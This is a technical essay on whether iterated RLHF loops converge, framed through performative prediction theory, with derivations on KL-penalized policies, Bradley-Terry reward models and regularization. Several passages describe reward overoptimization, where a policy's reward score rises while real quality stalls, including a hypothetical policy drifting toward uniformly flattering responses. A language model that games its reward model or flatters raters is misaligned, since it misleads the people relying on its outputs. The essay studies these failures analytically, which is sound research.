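# Where the performative prediction analogy breaks down for RLHF loops

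## Performative prediction and repeated RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Developers often repeat this cycle, so each new reward model learns from responses that the last one helped to shape. This raises the question of whether the loop settles, and if so, on what.

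Performative prediction is a general theory of loops like this one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) developed it for predictive models whose use changes the population they describe. The theory is easiest to follow with the paper's own examples, which were credit scores, traffic forecasts and crime maps rather than language models.

### A lender and its applicants

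Suppose a bank uses a scoring rule to decide who gets loans. It fits the rule to past customers and finds that people with few open credit lines tend to repay. Once applicants learn of the rule, some close credit lines before they apply. This doesn't make them better able to repay, so the people with few credit lines are now a different mix from those in the bank's records, and the rule overrates them. The bank refits the rule to new data, applicants adjust to the new rule, and the bank has to refit again.

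In a simulation of this case, Perdomo and colleagues assumed that an applicant changes a feature from x to x − εφ, where φ is the weight the rule puts on that feature when it predicts default, and ε is larger when applicants can alter the feature more easily. Some features, such as age, stay fixed.

The theory leaves the mechanism open and keeps only its result. Let φ stand for the parameters of a model. (Most of the papers write θ; here φ will later belong to the reward model.) The distribution map D is a function that sends φ to D(φ), the distribution of data that appears once φ is in use. In the lender's case one draw z from D(φ) is one applicant, with the features they show after adjusting and a record of whether they defaulted. Write ℓ(z; φ) for the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction on z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

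PR(φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(φ).

The decoupled risk separates the model that produced the data from the model under evaluation:

DPR(φ, φ′) = E[ℓ(z; φ′)], with z drawn from D(φ).

A bank can estimate the decoupled risk from its own files. The applicants in them faced rule φ, and the bank works out how well rule φ′ would have predicted their defaults. Repeated refitting does this over and over, and each time deploys the rule that comes out best:

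φₜ₊₁ = G(φₜ), where G(φ) is the φ′ that minimises DPR(φ, φ′).

A performatively stable point φₛ is a model with the lowest loss of all models on the data it induces, so refitting returns it unchanged (G(φₛ) = φₛ). A performatively optimal point φₒ is a model that minimises the performative risk PR(φ).

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. To test a model for stability, the bank deploys it, collects data, refits, and sees whether the model changed. To test for optimality, the bank would need to know what data every other model would lead to, but it has only seen data from the models it deployed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model doesn't contradict it, even if a better model exists.

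### When refitting converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated refitting ends at a stable point. Two of them concern the loss. It must be smooth with constant β, meaning that its gradient with respect to φ changes by at most β times any change in the data point or in φ. It must also be strongly convex with constant γ, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ, so that it has a single lowest point and no flat floor. The remaining condition concerns the distribution map, which must have a finite sensitivity ε:

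W₁(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε‖φ − φ′‖ for all φ and φ′.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to carry probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Similar models, in short, must lead to similar data. Now let ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point φₛ, and refitting approaches it from any starting model φ₀, with

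‖φₖ − φₛ‖ ≤ ρᵏ‖φ₀ − φₛ‖

after k refits. This is convergence at a linear rate: the bound on the remaining distance shrinks by the same factor each time.

The reason is that refitting is a contraction; it brings any two models closer together. Take two models φ and φ′ and the data that each induces. By sensitivity, the two distributions lie at most ε‖φ − φ′‖ apart. By smoothness, the gradients of the expected loss on the two distributions then differ by at most εβ‖φ − φ′‖ at any point. At G(φ′), the best fit to the data from φ′, the gradient on those data is zero, so on the data from φ it is at most εβ‖φ − φ′‖. Strong convexity turns a small gradient into a small distance, since a point with gradient g lies within g/γ of the minimum. Hence

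‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖φ − φ′‖.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances by a factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each condition is needed. They constructed cases in which refitting never converges because strong convexity or smoothness is missing, or because ρ is 1 or above. If the distribution map jumps, there may be no stable point. The theorem also assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution D(φₜ) at every step. Their guarantee for finite samples is weaker. It requires ρ below one half and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, and it only places the models in a small neighbourhood of the stable point.

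### A one-dimensional example

In a simple example, the model is a single number φ, the loss is (z − φ)², and every data point z equals a + bφ. When the model's guess φ moves by one unit, the data move by b. *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a conference tutorial by Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), uses a noisy version of this problem. The worked numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any paper.

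The best fit to data at a + bφ is a + bφ itself, so the refitting rule is φₜ₊₁ = a + bφₜ. A stable point satisfies φ = a + bφ, which gives

φₛ = a/(1 − b).

The gradient of the loss is 2(φ − z), so β and γ both equal 2. The sensitivity is |b|, and therefore ρ = |b|.

When a = 1 and b = 0.5, the stable point is 2. Starting from 0, refitting gives 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The distance to 2 halves each time, as follows from the theorem for ρ = 0.5. If b is 1.2 instead, the stable point is 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5, and a model that began at exactly −5 would stay there. But starting from 0, refitting gives 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the distance from −5 grows by a fifth with every refit. So refitting may not reach a stable point even when one exists.

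In this example the stable point and the optimal point are the same. At a/(1 − b) the loss is zero, and adding noise of constant variance would raise every model's loss by an equal amount. They separate once φ changes how spread out the data are, as well as where their average lies. Keep a = 1 and b = 0.5, but let half of the data stay at 1 whatever the model, while the other half move to 1 + φ. The average is still 1 + 0.5φ, so every refit returns the same number as before and the stable point is still 2. At φ = 2 the data sit at 1 and 3, and the expected loss is 1. The performative risk, however, is now

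PR(φ) = ½(1 − φ)² + ½,

which is lowest at φ = 1. There the data sit at 1 and 2, and the expected loss is 0.5, half of what the stable model achieves.

Refitting cannot find the optimum, φ = 1, because on the data that φ = 2 induces, φ = 1 has a decoupled risk of 2, twice the loss of the model already in use. Its advantage appears only after deployment, when the upper half of the data moves from 3 down to 2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can lower performative risk. It can fit the current data better, which they call learning, or move the data to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. Refitting would also move the model away from the optimum if it started there. With φ = 1 deployed, the data are at 1 and 2 and have a mean of 1.5, so the next refit moves to 1.5, and later refits approach 2.

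Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss also changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. But closeness in parameters does not guarantee low performative risk. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give an example in which a feature x is either +1 or −1, an outcome occurs with probability 0.5 + εφx, and a model predicts 0.5 + φx under squared loss, so its predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Refitting converges to the stable point φ = 0 whenever ε is below 1. The performative risk is 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)φ², so for ε between 0.5 and 1 that stable point has the highest performative risk of any model. Predictions further from 0.5 would have made the outcomes more one-sided and thus easier to predict.

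### One round of RLHF

In RLHF, developers refit the reward model, which has parameters φ. The language model, or policy, has parameters θ and takes the place of the applicants as the part that reacts. Each round of the loop begins with a set of prompts, and the current policy generates two responses to each prompt x. In the first round, the policy is normally a supervised checkpoint, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The sampling must be random enough for the two responses to differ. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples each token from the five most probable ones when collecting comparisons, but evaluates its policies by always choosing the most probable token.

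Next, a person marks the better response in each pair. Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace the person with a larger reward model, called a gold reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates the whole loop this way, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label data for reward models with 70 and 160 million. In the simulation by Asghari and colleagues, the gold model's scores set the probability of each choice and the label is drawn at random from those probabilities, so the same pair could receive different labels on different draws.

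The developers then fit the reward model to the labels. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score r_φ(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(r_φ(x, y₂) − r_φ(x, y₁))).

Fitting φ means making the observed choices as probable as possible, that is, minimising the average of

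ℓ = log(1 + exp(r_φ(x, rejected) − r_φ(x, chosen))).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. When they are equal, the model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is ahead by 2 points, the model gives that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is behind by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. In the notation of performative prediction, this is the loop's loss ℓ(z; φ), where a data point z consists of a prompt, two responses and a label.

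With the reward model fixed, the policy trains against it. The objective is

E[r_φ(x, y)] − κ KL(π_θ ‖ π₀),

where π_θ is the policy and π₀ a reference policy, typically the supervised checkpoint. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy comes to favour text that the reference would rarely write. The coefficient κ sets the price of that drift. The point of the penalty is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model has data.

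In practice, the penalty coefficient κ can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of reward, and they suspected it might be unnecessary. Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001.

The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses from the policy, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, lowers the probability of the rest, and clips each update so that a single step cannot change the probabilities very much. Other algorithms can be used instead. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop behind Meta's social chat characters. They began with a different method and moved to GRPO, which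 compares several responses to the same prompt and keeps a KL term.

The next round starts when the newly trained policy writes the responses for a new set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues proposed this procedure as iterated online RLHF. They add the new comparisons to the old ones, train new reward models on the mixture, train new policies against those, and begin again. The details vary considerably between groups. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bai's team worked on a roughly weekly cadence, while the developers of Llama 2 started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. In the periodic version that Asghari and colleagues tested, each round collects 25,600 comparisons, after which both the reward model and the policy are reset to their initial parameters and retrained on all the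 data so far. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their model, the last eight after public release.

### Why developers repeat the rounds

A reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and policy training moves the policy away from those responses, toward whatever scores highest. Bai and colleagues observed this when they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. At first, both models' scores showed similar improvement in the policy. At higher scores they diverged, and the model not used in training scored the policy lower. This is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues attributed it to a lack of data at the high end of the scale. The newly trained policy is the obvious source of such data,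 since it has learned to produce high-scoring responses.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" tested whether comparisons from later models help, using two runs with identical settings and equally large datasets. One run used about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The other used an even mixture of comparisons from early and later models, including policies from previous rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come from extra data alone. Predicting which response people prefer also gets harder as the policies improve. The paper's final reward model picked the preferred response 74% of the time on comparisons from early models and 67% on comparisons from the repeated rounds.

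Wolf and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulation, using four rounds and a 410-million-parameter policy. After a single round, the gold reward model's score dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from its reference. When they repeated the rounds, restarting the policy from the supervised checkpoint each time, the score stayed positive at that distance. The improvement tapered off after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

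The production figures from Nie and colleagues show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. Their November 2024 model agreed with annotators on 61.9% of the comparisons in the next batch, collected in late December, while its successor, which was trained on that batch, agreed on 74.2%. Not all of that gap is due to the new policy, since the users and the product were changing over the same months, and a model naturally does better on a batch it has trained on. Version 12 also shows what happens when policy training goes too far. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the 50–65% normal for successful releases, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test.

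### The input to the distribution map

This closely resembles repeated refitting, and Wolf and colleagues formulate the RLHF loop that way. But before any conditions on smoothness or convexity, the theory assumes that the distribution map D depends only on the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly that the map stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a map stateless. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as reacting to every model as though it were the first one ever deployed.

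Even for the lender this is an idealisation, because applicants take time to work out a new rule and their old habits persist for a while. It is less accurate for RLHF. The responses come from the policy θ, which the reward model φ affects only through a training run. The resulting θ also depends on the run's starting policy, value of κ, number of steps, sample of prompts and random seed, and D(φ) includes none of these.

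## How the RLHF loop is written as performative prediction

Wolf and colleagues map RLHF onto performative prediction in a short appendix to their study of repeated rounds. The reward model takes the place of the lender's scoring rule. Deploying it means training a policy against it, and D(φ) is the distribution of prompts x and responses y when the responses come from the policy "optimised for" r_φ. The appendix treats the reward model as the deployed model, though one could also choose the policy, since users interact only with the policy. Wolf and colleagues describe repeated RLHF as a simulation of performative prediction, specifically a version of strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier.

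The RLHF loop resembles strategic classification more closely than the appendix spells out. In the lender simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, each applicant picks the features x′ that maximise a utility minus a penalty for moving. The utility is −φ·x′, since applicants want a low default score, and the penalty is ‖x′ − x‖²/2ε, so each applicant moves to x − εφ. In RLHF the policy also maximises a score minus a penalty, which is κ times the divergence from the reference policy. Applicants react more strongly when the penalty for moving is small, and one would expect the same of a policy when κ is small. But Perdomo and colleagues compute each applicant's best response from a formula, whereas RLHF developers use whatever policy a training run produces.

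The two solution concepts carry over directly. A performatively optimal reward model has the lowest expected loss on responses from the policy trained against it. A performatively stable reward model does not change after another round. Wolf and colleagues add that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, because it still performs optimally on the distribution it induces. A stable reward model is optimal on that distribution by definition, but concluding that it is not over-optimised needs an extra assumption, because the comparisons are only between the policy's own responses. Suppose policy training has made every response equally flattering, which the raters dislike. No comparison then includes both a flattering answer and a plain one, so a reward model that wrongly scores flattery higher fits the data as well as one that doesn't. Refitting can leave that reward model unchanged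 even though the policy is worse than the one the developers started with.

The appendix also defines D(φ) over single responses, but the Bradley-Terry loss needs two responses and a label. A simple fix is to draw both responses from the same policy and let the label depend only on the prompt and the two responses.

Wolf and colleagues write that, with PPO, even a slight change to the reward model can move "the optimal policy" a long way. The map is therefore generally not ε-sensitive, so the convergence theorem does not guarantee linear convergence. They suggest that adjusting the procedure to meet the theorem's conditions could still bring it close to linear convergence, but don't say how.

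This caveat covers both PPO, an algorithm whose result depends on how it is run, and the optimal policy, which depends on the objective and not on the algorithm used to find it. To see which of the two causes trouble, we need to work out what "optimised for" means.

### What the training run depends on

The algorithm that Wolf and colleagues give in the body of their paper already has more inputs than D(φ). Its training step takes a reward model and a starting policy. Written in full, the training operator for round k is

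policy_k = Train(φ_k, starting policy, λ, prompts, ξ),

where λ stands for the training settings and ξ for all the random draws made along the way.

| Argument | From round to round | In the runs of Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model φ_k | Changes by design | Refit every round |
| Starting policy | Fixed with a reset, changes with a warm start | Supervised checkpoint, previous policy, or an interpolation between earlier policies |
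| Reference policy for the KL penalty (part of λ) | Fixed or changing | Supervised checkpoint; with interpolation, the new starting policy |
| κ, number of steps, learning rate, clipping (rest of λ) | Fixed unless developers retune | κ = 0.0001, 6,000 PPO steps, initial learning rate of one millionth, clipping range 0.2 |
| Prompts | Fixed pool, random sample | Policy training and preference collection use separate pools of 20,000 instructions each |
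| Random draws ξ (sampled tokens, batch order) | Random | Eight seeds for nearly every configuration |

Only the first row appears in D(φ). The notation is valid only if every other row stays the same in all rounds or has no effect on the result. Developers of a production loop may well change λ on purpose. The Meta team behind the social chat characters replaced its training algorithm between versions, so the same reward model would have produced a different policy early in the project than late in it.

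Even φ_k can be ambiguous. Wolf and colleagues also tried training the policy on the average or the minimum of the scores from all reward models so far, and on a single model with averaged weights. In those variants, the latest reward model alone does not determine what the policy is trained to maximise. Their most successful variant also fits each reward model to the comparisons from every round so far, which is not the refit that the theorem describes.

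A developer could ensure that D(φ) exists by using the same checkpoint, settings, prompts, prompt order and seed in every round. Train would then be a function of φ, apart from any nondeterminism in the hardware. But changing the seed would change the function, so a reward model that is stable under one seed may not be stable under another.

### Exact optimization gives a distribution map

There is a case in which the extra arguments drop out without anyone freezing them. Fix the reference policy π₀, the coefficient κ and the distribution of prompts, and suppose that training finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective from the previous section. For each prompt x, that optimum is

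π*_φ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)/κ) / Z_φ(x),

where Z_φ(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exact policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

The proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in a few lines, consists of rewriting the objective. For any policy π and any prompt,

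E[r_φ(x, y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π₀) = κ log Z_φ(x) − κ KL(π ‖ π*_φ).

The first term on the right doesn't involve π. The second is zero when π equals π*_φ and negative otherwise, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π*_φ is the only best policy. The objective is a sum with one term per prompt, so the best policy on one prompt doesn't depend on how often the others occur. The prompt distribution still affects D(φ), because it determines which prompts appear in the data.

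Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same formula under the condition that the average of exp(r_φ/κ) over the reference policy's responses is finite. A cap on response length guarantees this, because it makes the set of possible responses finite (Wolf and colleagues cap responses at 256 new tokens in their experiments). The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a neural network may only approximate the one the formula gives. Many settings of the network's parameters θ may also represent the same distribution, which doesn't matter here because the raters see only the responses.

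When the solution is unique, every successful run ends at the same policy, whatever the starting policy, number of steps, learning rate or seed. D(φ) is then well defined as the distribution of data produced by drawing a prompt, drawing two responses from π*_φ, and having the rater label them. A loop that starts at the reference policy π₀, the supervised checkpoint, also fits this setup. A reward model that gives every response the same score leaves π₀ unchanged, so comparisons sampled from π₀ are the data that model induces.

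In this case D depends on φ only through the differences between scores for the same prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores cancels in Z_φ. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) develops a version of the theory for maps of this type, in which the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The paper takes this approach because users normally see only the predictions. It measures change in the data distribution with the χ² divergence, which is finite only if the distributions cover the same data points. Exact policies meet that requirement because the exponential factor is never zero, so π*_φ gives nonzero probability to every response that π₀ does.

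Actual training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods and GRPO use surrogate objectives that differ from the exact one. In performative prediction, the exact policy corresponds to an environment that has finished reacting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the standard theory assumes such an equilibrium, with the distribution becoming D(φ) at some unspecified time after deployment and staying there until the next deployment. A policy whose training stops after 6,000 steps may not have reached equilibrium.

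### How steep the exact map is

Exact optimization settles whether the map exists, but whether refitting converges also depends on how fast the map changes. Wolf and colleagues don't calculate that rate, but it can be calculated from the formula for π*_φ.

Take two reward models φ and φ′ whose scores differ by at most δ on every response to every prompt. The logarithm of the ratio between their exact policies is

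log(π*_φ(y|x)/π*_φ′(y|x)) = (r_φ(x, y) − r_φ′(x, y))/κ − log(Z_φ(x)/Z_φ′(x)).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the first lies between −δ/κ and δ/κ, so the log ratio varies by at most 2δ/κ across responses. This spread is called the Hilbert distance between the two distributions, written H.

Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, proved a sharp bound that turns H into a total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it is at most tanh(H/4). (Their own norm is twice as large, so their formula has an additional factor of 2.) The function tanh grows in proportion to its argument while the argument is small and then levels off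 at 1. With H at most 2δ/κ, the result is

TV(π*_φ, π*_φ′) ≤ tanh(δ/2κ).

A policy can reach this limit. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and the reference policy writes each half the time. One reward model scores A at δ/2 and B at −δ/2, and the other does the reverse, so their scores differ by exactly δ on both answers. The exact policy for the first reward model writes A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ/κ)), the exact policy for the second writes B with that probability, and the gap between the two policies is tanh(δ/2κ).

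The result therefore depends on the size of δ relative to κ. The table gives the bound for κ = 1, κ = 0.001 (used by Bai and colleagues) and κ = 0.0001 (from Wolf and colleagues).

| Largest score difference δ | κ = 1 | κ = 0.001 | κ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With κ = 1, the bound reaches 0.46 only when two reward models disagree by a full point. With κ = 0.0001, it reaches 0.46 when they disagree by 0.0001 points, and if they disagree by 0.001 points, the policies may barely overlap.

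Preference data cannot resolve differences that small. If the scores of two reward models differ by at most 0.001, their predicted preference probabilities differ by at most 0.05 percentage points. Telling a preference of 50% from one of 50.05% at two standard errors would take about 4 million labels on that one pair. Wolf and colleagues collect comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. So two reward models can fit the data equally well and make nearly identical predictions, yet have exact policies that write entirely different responses.

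The loop's data consist of pairs. Two independent draws from each policy can at most double the total variation distance, because the pairs differ only if the first responses differ or the second ones do. The label adds nothing, as the rater applies the same standard whichever policy wrote the responses, and averaging over a fixed prompt distribution cannot increase the distance either. Therefore

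TV(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ 2 tanh(δ/2κ) ≤ δ/κ.

This assumes that the developers sample from the unmodified policy. Wolf and colleagues generate responses with top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A small change in the probabilities can change which tokens are kept. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.601, 0.3 and 0.099, the sampler drops the third. At 0.599, 0.3 and 0.101, it keeps all three, and the third appears about a tenth of the time. Sampling from the five most probable tokens, as in the simulation by Asghari and colleagues, causes a similar jump when the fifth and sixth tokens swap places. With such a sampler, D can be discontinuous even if the exact policy changes smoothly.

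### From steepness to a condition for convergence

The theorem measures change in the data by the Wasserstein-1 distance per unit change in the parameters, so two conversions remain. Suppose that moving the parameters by one unit changes any score by at most M. Two reward models at distance ‖φ − φ′‖ then have scores that differ by at most δ = M‖φ − φ′‖. Suppose also that no two data points lie further apart than d. To turn one distribution into the other, one has to move only the share of probability on which they differ, over a distance of at most d, so W₁ is at most d times the total variation distance. Together these give

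ε ≤ dM/κ and ρ = εβ/γ ≤ dMβ/(κγ).

The theorem guarantees convergence if κ is larger than dMβ/γ. With everything else fixed, lowering κ from 1 to 0.0001 makes the bound on ρ 10,000 times larger.

We can see how restrictive this condition is in a simple reward model. Let the score be a weighted sum of fixed features, r_φ(x, y) = φ·h(x, y), where the feature vector h has length at most 1, so M = 1. The developers add the usual penalty (γ/2)‖φ‖² to the loss, which makes it strongly convex with constant γ. Texts have no natural distance, so we count any two different data points as one unit apart, which makes d = 1. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on one comparison has length at most 2, so the gradients on two comparisons can differ by at most 4, which is the value of β that the contraction argument needs. The condition becomes κγ > 4.

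For κ = 0.0001, γ must exceed 40,000, and a penalty that large shrinks φ almost to zero. At the best fit, the penalty's gradient, γφ, balances a loss gradient of length at most 2, so ‖φ‖ is at most 2/γ, which is less than κ/2. All scores then lie within a range narrower than κ, and an exact policy trained on them stays within an eighth of a nat of the reference policy. Raising κ does not let the policy move further, because the permitted range of scores grows in proportion to κ, so exp(r_φ/κ) stays just as close to 1. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the policies moved hundreds of nats.

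These constants are worst-case because the bound allows for two reward models that disagree in the most damaging way on every prompt, and successive refits in a real loop may never do so. When ρ is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but refitting may still converge. Still, the guarantee covers only loops in which the policy hardly changes, and developers run RLHF to change the policy.

### A steep map and a missing map

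The calculation makes the caveat of Wolf and colleagues more precise. If optimization is exact, samples come directly from the policy, κ is above zero and scores change at a bounded rate, the map has a finite sensitivity ε. This ε may be far too large for the theorem, but D(φ), the refitting rule G and "stable" are still well defined. Developers can reduce the sensitivity by raising κ or regularising the reward model more strongly, but the policy then learns less.

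The sensitivity becomes infinite only when κ reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that as κ shrinks, the exact policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference policy can produce. In that limit, the policy jumps from one response to another when the two best swap places. Perdomo and colleagues show how a jump can prevent a stable point, using a model that predicts a single number between 0 and 1. If the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower, refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable point exists, even though the map is well defined.

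A different problem arises when training only approximates the optimum. Suppose the developers train two policies against the same reward model, one from the supervised checkpoint and one from last round's policy, and stop both after 6,000 steps. The two policies will generally write different responses. Refitting the reward model on comparisons from one policy might return φ unchanged while refitting on comparisons from the other does not, so whether φ is stable depends on the run. This can happen however weakly the policy reacts to changes in φ. This procedure is not stateless in the sense of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, so it has no ε to estimate. Increasing κ does not by itself solve the problem, because a run that stops early still depends on its starting point.

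## Refitting the reward model: uniqueness and convergence

Even if the developers have a fixed distribution map, for instance because they train every policy to the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the convergence theorem also requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex in the reward model's parameters. Most reward models are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is not strongly convex.

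### Many reward models with the same loss

Adding 5 points to a reward model's score for every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so it doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) calls two reward models equivalent if their scores differ by some δ(x) that depends only on the prompt. Every reward model equivalent to a best fit is therefore also a best fit, whereas a strongly convex loss would have a single minimizer.

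The loss also curves less as the gap between two scores grows. Its second derivative with respect to the gap is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.105 at a gap of 2 points and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. If raters always prefer one response to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so there is no finite best fit.

When there are several best fits, Perdomo and colleagues let the refitting rule G return any of them. Under exact optimization, the choice between equivalent reward models doesn't affect the policy, since the constant by which they differ cancels in the policy's formula. But PPO judges each response against a learned estimate of the expected score. If the developers add 5 points to every score and the estimate starts from the same place as before, every response at first beats the estimate by 5 points more than it would have, and PPO reinforces whatever the policy happened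 to write. Wu and colleagues proved that PPO can make different updates for equivalent reward models, even with the same random seed and the same batch.

A convention can remove the ambiguity. For a fixed list of items, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. Similarly, a reward model's scores for each prompt can be made to average zero over some reference set of responses. Ratings can also fix the constant. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained some reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's responses and others only on the rating differences within a prompt. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those that learned the averages picked better responses from a pool covering many prompts, by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The others were slightly better at ranking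 responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). The constant can therefore carry useful information, but comparisons within a prompt cannot determine it, and it does not affect an exactly optimized policy.

Reordering the units in a neural network's hidden layer, together with their weights, also leaves every output unchanged. The 6-unit layer that Mofakhami and colleagues used in their experiments has 720 such orderings. A refit may therefore return the same scoring function with different parameters, and the test G(φ) = φ would fail even though the function had not changed. Wolf and colleagues also randomly initialise the output layer of each reward model, so even two refits on identical data would generally end at different parameters.

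### What an L2 penalty restores

Developers can recover strong convexity by freezing the network except for its last layer, which leaves the linear reward model of the previous section (score φ·h(x, y), with h of length at most 1), and adding the same L2 penalty. A comparison enters the loss only through u, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, so the loss is

log(1 + exp(−φ·u)) + (γ/2)‖φ‖².

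The penalized loss has exactly one minimizer, which is finite even if one response always wins. The penalty also determines the constant δ(x), because a feature that depends only on the prompt is zero in every u and the penalty pushes its weight to zero. The same penalty on a whole network would not guarantee a unique minimizer, since reordering the hidden units changes neither the network's output nor the penalty.

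The theorem now requires ε to be below γ/β. The previous section counted any two different comparisons as equally far apart. The distance between their vectors u is a more lenient measure, because similar texts are close together. The gradient then changes by at most 1 + ‖φ‖/2 per unit of change in u, which is the β in the contraction argument. A reward model with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.69. The best fit has a loss no higher than this, so (γ/2)‖φ‖² is at most 0.69 and ‖φ‖ is at most 1.18/√γ.

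| Penalty γ | Largest ‖φ‖ | β | ε must be below | Furthest the data can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.035 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 0.0015 | 0.034 |
| 0.001 | 37.2 | 19.6 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

The last column multiplies ε by the largest distance between two fitted reward models. The theorem covers only loops in which replacing any fitted reward model with any other moves the comparisons by less than 4γ. With γ = 0.01, that limit is 0.04, or 1% of the maximum distance of 4 between two vectors u.

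A larger γ allows the data to move more but makes the reward model less accurate. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, a reward gap of 2 points, and the two answers have features +1 and −1. Even with unlimited comparisons of this pair, the best fit predicts 84% when γ is 0.1 and 69% when γ is 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that extra regularization can force ρ below 1 but eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

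### Conditions on predictions instead of parameters

Mofakhami and colleagues avoid the problem of duplicate parameters by measuring the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions, taken over the data that existed before any deployment. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with constant γ.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is never larger than M.
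- The χ² divergence between the data that two models induce is at most ε times the squared distance between the models.
- The squared distance between two models is at most C times what it would be on the data that any model induces.

If the set of prediction functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members, one refit multiplies the distance between models by at most √(Cε)M/γ. When this factor is below 1, refitting converges to one stable prediction function, even if many parameter settings produce it.

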